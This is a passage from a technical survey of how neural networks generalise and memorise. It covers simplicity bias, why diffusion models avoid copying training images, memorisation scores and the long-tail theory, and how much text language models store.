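Enough data can make up for much of this. Bachmann and his co-authors trained fully connected networks with modern techniques, either from scratch or after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet with about 12 million pictures in 11,000 classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

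| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, from scratch, no augmentation | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected, from scratch, augmentation | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Fully connected, pretrained with augmentation | 94.2 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, averaging over 100 crops of each test picture | 95.5 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
| Convolutional (ResNet18), from scratch, augmentation | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

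With pretraining, the fully connected network outperformed ResNet18 on both CIFAR datasets, but the pretraining used about 240 times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains, and ResNet18 was not pretrained. On ImageNet, the fully connected network remained 18 points behind. Part of that gap may come from resolution, because the fully connected networks were given images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

Without augmentation, a network pretrained on all 12 million extra pictures reached only 69.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than a network trained from scratch with augmentation. Random crops and flips teach the network that an object keeps its label when it moves, which is much of what convolution builds in. Bachmann and colleagues found that augmentation also made the first layer's features more localised.

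With ten times the computation, fully connected networks did best with about 4.5 times as many examples and 2.2 times as many parameters, whereas transformers do best when both grow about equally. Larger batches improved the fully connected networks' results, although Keskar and colleagues found that larger batches made results worse, so the effect of an optimiser's settings can depend on the architecture.

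Goldblum and colleagues, like Wilson, prefer soft inductive biases to hard constraints such as weight sharing. Vision transformers support this view, since they have weaker built-in assumptions than convolutional networks but outperform them on very large datasets. With only 50,000 training images, hard constraints still help a great deal. Bachmann and his co-authors also cite an experiment in which d'Ascoli and co-workers trained a convolutional network for a while, then removed the constraints and continued training it as a fully connected network. It performed well if the first stage was long enough. Good solutions therefore exist among fully connected networks, and gradient descent can stay near them, but it rarely finds them from random weights.

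### When the simplest pattern is the wrong one

A preference for simple patterns can also make predictions worse. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class combined zeros with cars and the other combined ones with trucks, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four kinds of convolutional network reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their predictions, while swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. One of these kinds of network could classify the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

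They found the same when the simple feature was less reliable. In an artificial dataset with 50 features, one feature separated the classes with a single threshold but was right only 95% of the time. Each of the others determined the label perfectly, but the classes alternated along it in seven bands. Without the simple feature, fully connected networks learned the bands and reached 100% test accuracy. When it was included, they ignored the bands and stayed at about 95%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions, even though the bands would have classified every example correctly.

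These results conflict with the idea that training finds the widest margin, because a wide-margin classifier would combine all the features. Shah and his co-authors proved for a simplified dataset that a network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on the simple feature after a fixed number of steps. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, made this more rigorous by defining what counts as a feature. Shah's datasets are artificial, but the same reliance on simple features could explain why a classifier recognises water birds by the water behind them and fails when one stands on land.

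More data can change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network behaves as if it were minimising the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and the labels given that rule. If a rule takes $L$ bits and leaves $\ell$ bits per label, the total for $N$ examples is $L + N\ell$. A complex rule then replaces a simple one at

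$$N = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}.$$

For example, if a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, and a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1 bits per label, the switch from colour to shape comes at 4,750 examples.

Marty and his co-authors tested this on coloured digits by varying how reliable and how complex the features were. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually. Part of this agreement is built in, because they measured a rule's length by how many examples a network needs to learn it. But they measured each feature separately, and the formula then predicted which one a network would use when both were present. Shah's networks may have had too few examples to make the bands worthwhile.

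More data did not always help. When the pictures also carried watermarks that predicted the label but came in many patterns, networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape. With more data, they relied on the watermarks instead, which would not work on pictures from another source.

### Tasks that need complicated functions

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, asked which tasks suit the usual bias towards simple functions. They replaced the ReLU in small fully connected networks with a function optimised for accuracy on held-out data. This barely improved image classification, and when the search started from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant already in common use. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the optimised functions closed the gap by allowing sharper jumps.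 A small change in one table entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, whereas a small change in one pixel rarely does.

This qualifies Goldblum's result on tables. A general preference for simplicity is enough for good predictions on many kinds of data, but a different bias may give better ones. The same seems to apply to grokking. On modular addition, networks with a suitable activation function generalised about ten times as fast as ReLU networks, and did so almost as soon as they had fitted the training set.

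Teney's group also tried to change which feature a network prefers, using pictures that combined a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. ReLU networks used only the digit, and their accuracy from the photograph alone was no better than chance. With an activation function optimised for the photographs, the network relied more on them, but after enough further training it went back to using mainly the digits.

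## Why do image generators not simply reproduce their training images?

A classifier can fit every training label and still predict well on other pictures, because the training labels do not determine those predictions. In diffusion models, a leading type of image generator, only one function minimises the training loss exactly, and a generator that used it could produce only its training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, therefore argue that benign overfitting cannot explain why these models generalise. Diffusion models produce new images only because training does not reach the optimum, and the puzzle is why the function they learn instead is useful.

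### Learning to remove noise

Each training step takes an image $x$ and adds random noise of strength $\sigma$:

$$y = x + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ holds an independent standard normal number for every number in the image. The network $f$ receives $y$ and has to predict $x$. Its loss is the average of $\lVert f(y, \sigma) - x\rVert^2$ over the training images, the noise and a range of noise strengths, from barely visible to so strong that nothing of the image can be made out.

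To generate an image, we start from pure noise and remove it gradually. One simple rule for going from noise strength $\sigma$ to a lower strength $\sigma'$ is

$$y_{\text{new}} = y + \Big(1 - \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\Big)\big(f(y,\sigma) - y\big).$$

If the noise strength halves, the image moves halfway towards the network's current prediction. The first predictions are blurred averages of many possible images, and they become more definite as the noise falls.

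### The best possible denoiser

Suppose there are $n$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, all equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a noisy image $y$ came from $x_i$ is

$$w_i(y) = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(-\lVert y - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

For this $y$, a prediction $f$ has an average squared error of $\sum_i w_i(y)\lVert f - x_i\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_i w_i(y)(f - x_i) = 0$, and since the weights add up to 1, the best prediction is

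$$f^*(y, \sigma) = \sum_i w_i(y)\,x_i.$$

The output that minimises the loss is an average of the training images, weighted by how close each is to the noisy input $y$. Gaussian noise can in principle turn any image into any $y$, so the loss determines the best output for every possible input, whereas in classification it does so only at the training points.

With two training points on a line, at $-1$ and $1$, the formula reduces to $f^*(y,\sigma) = \tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. If generation starts at $y = 1$ with $\sigma = 2$, and the noise strength halves at every step, the steps are as follows.

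| Noise strength $\sigma$ | Current value $y$ | Prediction $f^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The value converges to 1, as does every positive starting value, while negative starting values converge to $-1$. This generator would never produce 0.3, even if the two points were a sample from all the numbers between $-1$ and 1. The same happens with images. As Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, the closer $y$ comes to one training image, the more weight that image gets and the more strongly it pulls $y$ towards it, until $y$ becomes a copy.

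### Two networks trained on different faces

Real networks do copy when they have few images to learn from. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) trained pairs of networks on separate sets of photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and had both networks in each pair generate an image from the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies from its own set. With 1,000, the results resembled a training face but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which resembled no image in either training set.

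So the variance had almost vanished. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than similar errors on training and test images would be, but it is weak evidence that the bias is small, because two networks of the same design could make the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues point this out, and take the quality of the images as an informal sign that the bias is small too.

They also studied how the networks remove noise from an image. Locally, a denoiser splits the image into components and shrinks each by some factor. For a component of strength $a$ in the clean image and noise level $\sigma$, the ideal factor is $a^2/(a^2 + \sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 1$, a component of strength 3 should keep 90% of its size and one of strength 0.3 only 8%. The trained networks used wave-like components that follow the contours in the picture and fill its even regions, which suit photographs well. The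 networks still partly used them on artificial images for which other components would have been better, so this tendency comes at least partly from the networks themselves.

### Local patches

Kamb and Ganguli derived what a network would generate if it fell short of the optimum only because convolution is local and shares weights across positions, which makes it translation-symmetric.

The best denoiser under these constraints is again a weighted average, but each pixel now has its own weights, which depend on how closely the patch around it matches patches of the training images. Different parts of the picture can therefore converge to different training images, forming a mosaic. Translation symmetry alone would produce only shifted copies of whole training images, and locality alone would keep each patch in its original position.

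In the paper's simplest example, the training set contains one black image and one white one, and the patches are three pixels by three. The unrestricted optimum can generate only those two images. The local version can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, such as one that is half black and half white. The number of these pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

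This theory predicts individual images. Given the same starting noise, its output matched that of trained convolutional networks (ResNets) with a median $r^2$ between 0.90 and 0.96 on four datasets, where 1 is a perfect match. Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the patch size to the trained networks rather than predicting it from the theory. The patches shrink as the noise falls, to less than about five pixels near the end. Patches this small can't keep distant parts of the picture consistent, which is why the theory and the networks both produced trousers with three legs, a well-known kind of flaw in image generators.

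The match is looser for networks with attention layers, which let each part of an image use information from every other part. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the unrestricted optimum. The attention layers often seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object.

But locality need not come from the architecture. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lukoianov and colleagues on the best linear denoiser, which depends only on how pixel values vary together in the data. Like trained networks, this denoiser uses mostly nearby pixels on natural images but also uses distant ones on aligned faces. Invisibly small changes to the training images altered which pixels a network relied on.

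Data statistics can't be the full answer either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained five versions of a U-Net, a common convolutional denoiser, on the same 1,000 faces. A U-Net shrinks the image several times with pooling layers and then enlarges it, so more pooling lets each output pixel depend on a larger area of the input.

| Version of the network | Generated images |
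|---|---|
| Standard, three pooling layers | fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | badly distorted faces |
| Three pooling layers, fewer channels | blurred faces |
| Three pooling layers, edges wrapped around | faces that ignore position |

The last two versions have the same reach as the standard one, so patch size is not the only architectural feature that matters. These are judgements by eye on a very small dataset, but changing one pooling layer determined whether the model copied its training images.

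### Memorisation starts later with more data

The standard U-Net can also memorise its training images if trained for long enough. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long that takes. They trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from its second nearest.

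For a network with four million parameters, image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and five million for 16,384. Between these two points, the network generated good new images. By these figures, a network with fewer than about 330 training images starts to copy before its images reach their best quality. Doubling the network's width halved both the time to reach the best quality and the time before copies appeared.

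The delay persisted when every training step used all the images, so that after a given number of steps the network had processed each image equally often, whatever the size of the dataset. The delay therefore does not arise only because each image comes up less often in a larger dataset.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the optimal denoiser. In the two-point example, $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ has a slope of $1/\sigma^2$ at zero. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope is 100, and the function jumps from nearly $-1$ to nearly 1 as $y$ increases by a few hundredths. Networks learn smooth functions first, as they do in classification, so they learn a smooth approximation of the denoiser long before they can reproduce such jumps.

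Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, worked out where the two times come from, for very wide networks that stay almost linear during training. Suppose that each of $n$ images with $d$ pixels appears with $m$ different samples of noise. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ in the neural tangent kernel takes a time of about

$$\tau \approx \frac{nm}{d\lambda}$$

to learn. The patterns that describe the images as a whole have eigenvalues proportional to $nm/d$, so $\tau$ does not depend on $n$. A second group of patterns describes the noise around individual images. Their eigenvalues are proportional to $m$, so $\tau$ is proportional to $n/d$, and ten times as many images take ten times as long to memorise. The second group exists only if the same image appears with more than one sample of noise, which is why ordinary regression has no counterpart to it.

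Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups in ordinary U-Nets, to which the calculation does not strictly apply. Adding a penalty that acted only on the second group suppressed memorisation, which is good evidence that the patterns in that group cause it.

### How the explanations combine

Locality and training time are connected, because networks that can use the whole image apparently begin by using patches. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, compared the local theory with two such kinds of network, U-Nets with attention layers and diffusion transformers. Early in training, the theory predicted their individual images well. The match peaked at an $r^2$ of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined.

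Hunt and his co-authors also calculated how large a patch can be before a local denoiser starts to memorise. Singling out one of $n$ training images takes $\ln n$ units of information, or about 15.6 bits for 50,000 images. If the noisy patch around a pixel contains more information than that about the original image, the weights concentrate on a single training image. If it contains less, they stay spread over many. At high noise each pixel contributes information in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, so a patch of $L \times L$ pixels reaches the limit when $L^2/\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\ln n$, which gives

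$$L_c \propto \sigma\sqrt{\ln n}.$$

The largest safe patch therefore shrinks as the noise falls, and the patches that trained networks use shrink too. Denoising generally works best with patches close to the largest safe size, because smaller patches leave out useful information.

This also suggests why a moderate number of photographs is enough. An unrestricted optimal denoiser avoids copying only if the dataset grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, whereas a local one needs the dataset to grow exponentially only with the information in a patch. In photographs, the patch size needed for good denoising rises almost in proportion to $\sigma$, as $L_c$ does, so larger pictures require few extra examples. Hunt and colleagues used artificial data to confirm where the limit lies. For real pictures they could compute only an upper bound on the information, and their theory covers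 only biases that restrict information.

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Larger networks began to memorise sooner, but the images they generated before that point were better. More data delayed memorisation and also improved the images. A simple ratio of capacity to data cannot explain both results. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best images, although the theories that predict this benefit are about the end of training, not the middle.

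Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large generators do not memorise their datasets because the time required grows in proportion to the number of images and soon exceeds the length of any realistic training run. This explanation is convincing for the datasets measured, but those contained tens of thousands of images, and commercial generators train on vastly more. What a network learns before it memorises is much less clear, and it is hard to measure because the usual scores compare generated images as a group with a set of real ones. In Marion and Wu's experiments, the scores against training and test images were almost the same even when the network was producing copies.

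### When generators do copy

The long delay protects a dataset as a whole, but not every image in it. Bonnaire and his co-authors cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two widely used generators, reproduced a non-negligible part of their training data. Images that occur many times in the training set are especially likely to be reproduced, because an image with 100 copies counts 100 times in the optimal denoiser's average.

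Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, showed how a network can copy some images and generalise on the rest. They analysed a denoiser with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = W_2\max(W_1^\top x,\, 0),$$

on data that form well-separated clusters. If there are at least as many hidden units as training images, one local minimum of the loss stores a rescaled training image in the weights of each unit. A noisy version of that image then activates essentially one unit, which they call a spiky representation. If there are many images per cluster and far fewer units, the units can instead store the main ways in which the images of a cluster vary. Each input then activates several of them, and the representation is balanced. When some clusters consist of one repeated image, a single network can do both, storing the repeated images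 and learning the statistics of the others.

Experiments with this small network matched the theory. After training on five faces, its weights looked like those faces, and after training on 10,000 they showed general patterns. But the theorems prove only that such minima exist, not that training finds them. They also link generalisation to a shortage of hidden units, whereas Bonnaire's networks generalised for a long time despite being large enough to memorise. The theory therefore describes the two outcomes better than it explains which one occurs.

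The description has proved useful in large models. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how unevenly an image activates a layer inside Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used this to tell 500 memorised images from 500 new ones. The test caught 96% of the memorised images at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the new ones. Unlike most earlier tests, it needs no text prompt. When the researchers adjusted the representation to alter an image's style, new images changed smoothly, while memorised images hardly responded at first and then changed abruptly.

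Copying can also be partial. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, repeated the comparison of networks trained on separate sets of faces, with 1,024 images each, and followed it through training. The two networks' images were most alike early on. They then became less alike, and closer to each network's own training faces, while the test loss was still falling. At the lowest test loss, some generated faces shared features with a particular training face, although fewer than one in a thousand met the usual criterion for a copy. Early stopping may therefore not be enough to protect private training images. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also cite Imagen, a Google image generator that sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly, although its developers had reported no overfitting.

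## How much do networks memorise in practice, and does it help?

Networks that generalise also memorise some of their training data. Image classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong labels and the labels of pictures that show no recognisable feature of their class. A network can fit such labels only by memorising them. To measure how common this is, we need a way to tell memorised labels from those the network could have worked out.

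### A score for memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares networks trained with and without the example in question. For example $i$ in a training set $S$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i],$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose that 100 networks trained on the full dataset all recognise an odd picture of a bee, but only 15 out of 100 do so when the picture is left out. Its score is 0.85. If 97 out of 100 recognise a more typical bee without having seen that picture, its score is 0.03.

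The average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap. Averaging the first probability over all examples gives the training accuracy, and averaging the second gives the accuracy on new data, because an example is new to a network trained without it. Inception's gap of 14 percentage points on the true CIFAR-10 labels therefore corresponds to an average score of about 0.14, and its gap of about 90 points on random labels corresponds to an average score of about 0.90.

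### The long tail

Feldman argues that if rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the data, a learner has to memorise some labels to predict as well as possible. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species seen from many angles, and a training set will contain just one example of some of these combinations. If the learner cannot work out such an example's label from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label to do well on other pictures of the same kind.

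Some of these single examples are hardly worth memorising, because their kind is so rare that it may never come up again. But a learner can't tell from one example how common its kind is. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples. A tenth of the population consists of 100 unusual kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and another tenth consists of 10,000 very rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. On average, about 37 of the unusual kinds and 99 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once. If the learner doesn't memorise these 136 examples and gets their kinds wrong, its error rises by 3.8 percentage points. The 37 unusual kinds account for 3.7 of those points, but the learner can't tell which ones they are, so it has to memorise all 136.

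In general, the cost of not fitting such an example is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind and $n$ is the number of examples. Feldman calculated this for 50,000 examples of 50,000 kinds, with the $i$-th most common kind having a frequency proportional to $1/i$ (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each costs about $0.47/n$ if the learner does not fit it. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these examples does about 7 points worse.

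The same argument can justify memorising wrong labels. A learner should trust the label of an example that is the only one of its kind, provided the label is more likely to be right than wrong. When the dataset contains many similar examples, the learner can infer the correct label from them, and memorising a wrong one may do harm. So aggressive memorisation helps only when most labels are right. This is compatible with Mallinar's finding that wrong labels reduce networks' accuracy roughly in proportion to their number, since the flipped labels in those experiments were not concentrated on rare kinds of example.

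As early evidence that memorisation helps, Feldman cites the lower accuracy of models trained with differential privacy, a guarantee that no single example has much influence on the trained model. This guarantee prevents models from memorising individual labels. In one study, models trained with it reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, whereas the same models reached 99.2% and 92.8% without it. But private training has other disadvantages, so memorisation may not account for the whole difference.

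### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real data. Computing the scores directly would have meant retraining many times without each example, which for 50,000 examples comes to millions of training runs. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that every run provided a network trained with some examples and without the others. This took 4,000 runs each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

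About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Some were unusual but correctly labelled, and others were ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised pictures therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled. But a network trained without them was only slightly less accurate, so patterns in the remaining pictures were enough to reach most of the full network's accuracy.

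The theory also predicts that single training examples should help with particular test examples. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised the chance of classifying the test picture correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, but only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary much less. The ImageNet pairs involved 2.9% of the test pictures, and most of those depended on just one training picture.

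They then retrained the CIFAR-100 network without the training pictures in these pairs, which were at most 2% of the training set. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%. Those 888 pictures accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. This is good evidence for the long-tail theory, because the memorised pictures helped with the test pictures they were paired with and hardly any others.

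Part of the benefit comes from flaws in the benchmark. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also questions whether the theory's settings resemble typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), another survey, notes that useful and useless examples can have equally high memorisation scores, so developers cannot use the score to decide which ones to delete.

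*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of features. A model that has memorised two rare features separately may be able to handle an input that contains both.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

The long-tail theory gives a reason to memorise, but does not explain how a network can store exceptions without damaging what it has learned from other examples. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this problem in a solvable model. To form the past tense, for example, an English speaker needs both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the exception "went".

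In their model, each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training labels follow a rule,

$$y = \mathrm{sign}(\langle w^*, x\rangle),$$

and the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$, the "facts", are coin flips. The learner does not know which are which. To the learner, the facts are simply label noise, as in work on benign overfitting, but here the learner is expected to remember them. Farné and colleagues measure both the error on new inputs that follow the rule and the error on the facts in the training set.

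A linear classifier cannot do well on both the rule and the facts. If it learned $w^*$ exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, since they have nothing to do with the rule. Stronger regularisation improves its accuracy on the rule up to a point, but makes it memorise fewer facts.

Kernel regression, which here is equivalent to an infinitely wide network with a random, fixed first layer, can do both. The kernel $K(\rho)$ measures the similarity of two inputs with normalised dot product $\rho$. In high dimensions, $\rho$ is close to 0 for two different inputs and equals 1 for an input compared with itself. Only two properties of the kernel therefore matter:

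$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0).$$

The first is the strength of the kernel's linear part, which can represent the rule. The second, $\mu_\star$, is the extra similarity that an input has only to itself. It lets the model correct its prediction at one training point with almost no effect elsewhere, much as the weak features do in benign overfitting. For a linear model, $\mu_\star = 0$.

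These corrections also affect how the model learns the rule. Because they can absorb whatever the linear part leaves unexplained, the linear part behaves as if it were under a ridge penalty of relative size $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$. With squared error and an explicit penalty $\lambda$, the error on the rule is lowest when

$$\frac{\lambda + \mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

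If $\mu_\star^2$ is too small to satisfy the equation on its own, the best predictions require a positive $\lambda$, and the model then fails to memorise some facts. If $\mu_\star^2$ is too large, the model memorises every fact but learns the rule less well than it could. When $\mu_\star^2$ alone satisfies the equation, fitting every label exactly also gives the lowest error the method can reach on the rule.

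With 10% facts, the right-hand side is 0.94. The ReLU kernel has a ratio $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ of 0.36, so it needs some explicit penalty to predict best. With two rule-following examples per input dimension, a kernel with the ideal ratio memorises every fact and has an error of 20.8% on the rule. The best possible predictor, which need not memorise any facts, has an error of 20.1%.

The ideal ratio depends on the share of facts, which a learner would not normally know. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, no kernel reaches both optima at once, although some come close. Memorising may also slow learning of the rule when data is plentiful. With squared error, the error on the rule falls only as $1/\sqrt{n/d}$, while the best possible predictor's falls as $1/(n/d)$, so 100 times as much data reduces it by a factor of 10 instead of 100. It is not known whether any network can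 learn at the faster rate and still remember the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tested trained networks. They labelled CIFAR-10 cats $+1$ and dogs $-1$, and added 1,228 cars with random labels to make a training set of 6,144 pictures. After training a convolutional network, they froze all but its last layer and refitted that layer with different penalties. With random, untrained features, the penalty that was best for cats and dogs made the network get many of the cars' labels wrong. With features from a trained four-layer network, the best penalty let it reproduce every car's label. Training can therefore produce features that suit both generalising and memorising, although nobody has explained how. The test was perhaps an easy one, because a network can easily tell cars from cats and dogs. Randomly labelled cats would have been harder to separate from the rest.

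### The storage capacity of language models

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, and their training loss does not reach zero. A model's loss on a passage the first time it is trained on it already measures performance on new data, so there is little generalisation gap to explain. The puzzle for these models is instead how much of the text they store, and how much of their ability comes from patterns rather than stored text.

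*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by compression. As with image labels, the higher the probability a model gives a text, the fewer bits the text takes to encode. If a good reference model needs 200 bits for a passage and the model under study needs only 150, the model under study has memorised 50 bits about that passage. The reference model accounts for anything predictable, because a model that correctly completes "$2^{100} =$" may have calculated the answer without having seen it.

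Morris and colleagues measured total capacity by training small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits of information and no pattern to learn. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store data.

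Other measurements also show capacity growing in proportion to the number of parameters, but give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Song and Ye measured about 0.8 bits with random labels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimates 0.5 to 1 bit. The figure evidently depends on the material and on how long the model trains, and 3.6 is best read as what small models can achieve under favourable conditions. The last of these studies also found that memorising one set of sequences made it easier to memorise new ones. Attri and Guth similarly observed that unrelated pictures seemed to help one another.

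Even at the highest figure, a model can store little of its training corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 per token. Such a model could memorise selected passages, but its predictions on most text have to come from patterns.

Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. For a given model, the amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset until the model was nearly full, then fell as the model began to generalise. The loss on new text peaked when the information in the dataset was close to the model's capacity, which is the double descent pattern again. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer store each passage separately has to save space by using what passages have in common. This explanation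 is plausible and fits the timing, but the experiments do not test it directly. It also cannot fully explain why image classifiers generalise, because they do so with plenty of capacity to spare.

### Text that models reproduce word for word

A model that memorises an average of 0.002 bits per token could still store a few passages completely. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs more often in the training data.

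Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 open models from six families, counting a passage as memorised if the model reproduced 32 tokens of it exactly. Within a family, the rate rose slowly with size. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 10,647 of the sampled passages and its 160-million-parameter model 2,278, a less than fivefold increase for 75 times as many parameters. Differences between families were much larger, up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which is trained only on program code, reproduced nearly 10% of the passages. Code also made up 79% of what the largest Pythia model had memorised, although the passages were sampled equally from 17 kinds of source.

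Exact reproduction does not prove memorisation, because some text is predictable. On the largest of Morris's deduplicated datasets, models completed training passages word for word hardly more often than passages they had never seen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes similar findings by Liu and co-workers. A fairer test extends Feldman's score to text by comparing models trained with and without a passage. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this counterfactual memorisation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that, by this measure, a model had memorised 0.5% of the code functions in its training data nearly word for word. A smaller model trained on the same data had memorised up to 50% less.

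In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. To separate the effect of repetition from that of predictability, they chose at random how many copies of each text to insert, from none to 256. More copies led to stronger memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer of them. Memorisation depended on how frequent a text was relative to the whole corpus, since the same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and memorised texts that appeared only in the last quarter better than those spread throughout.

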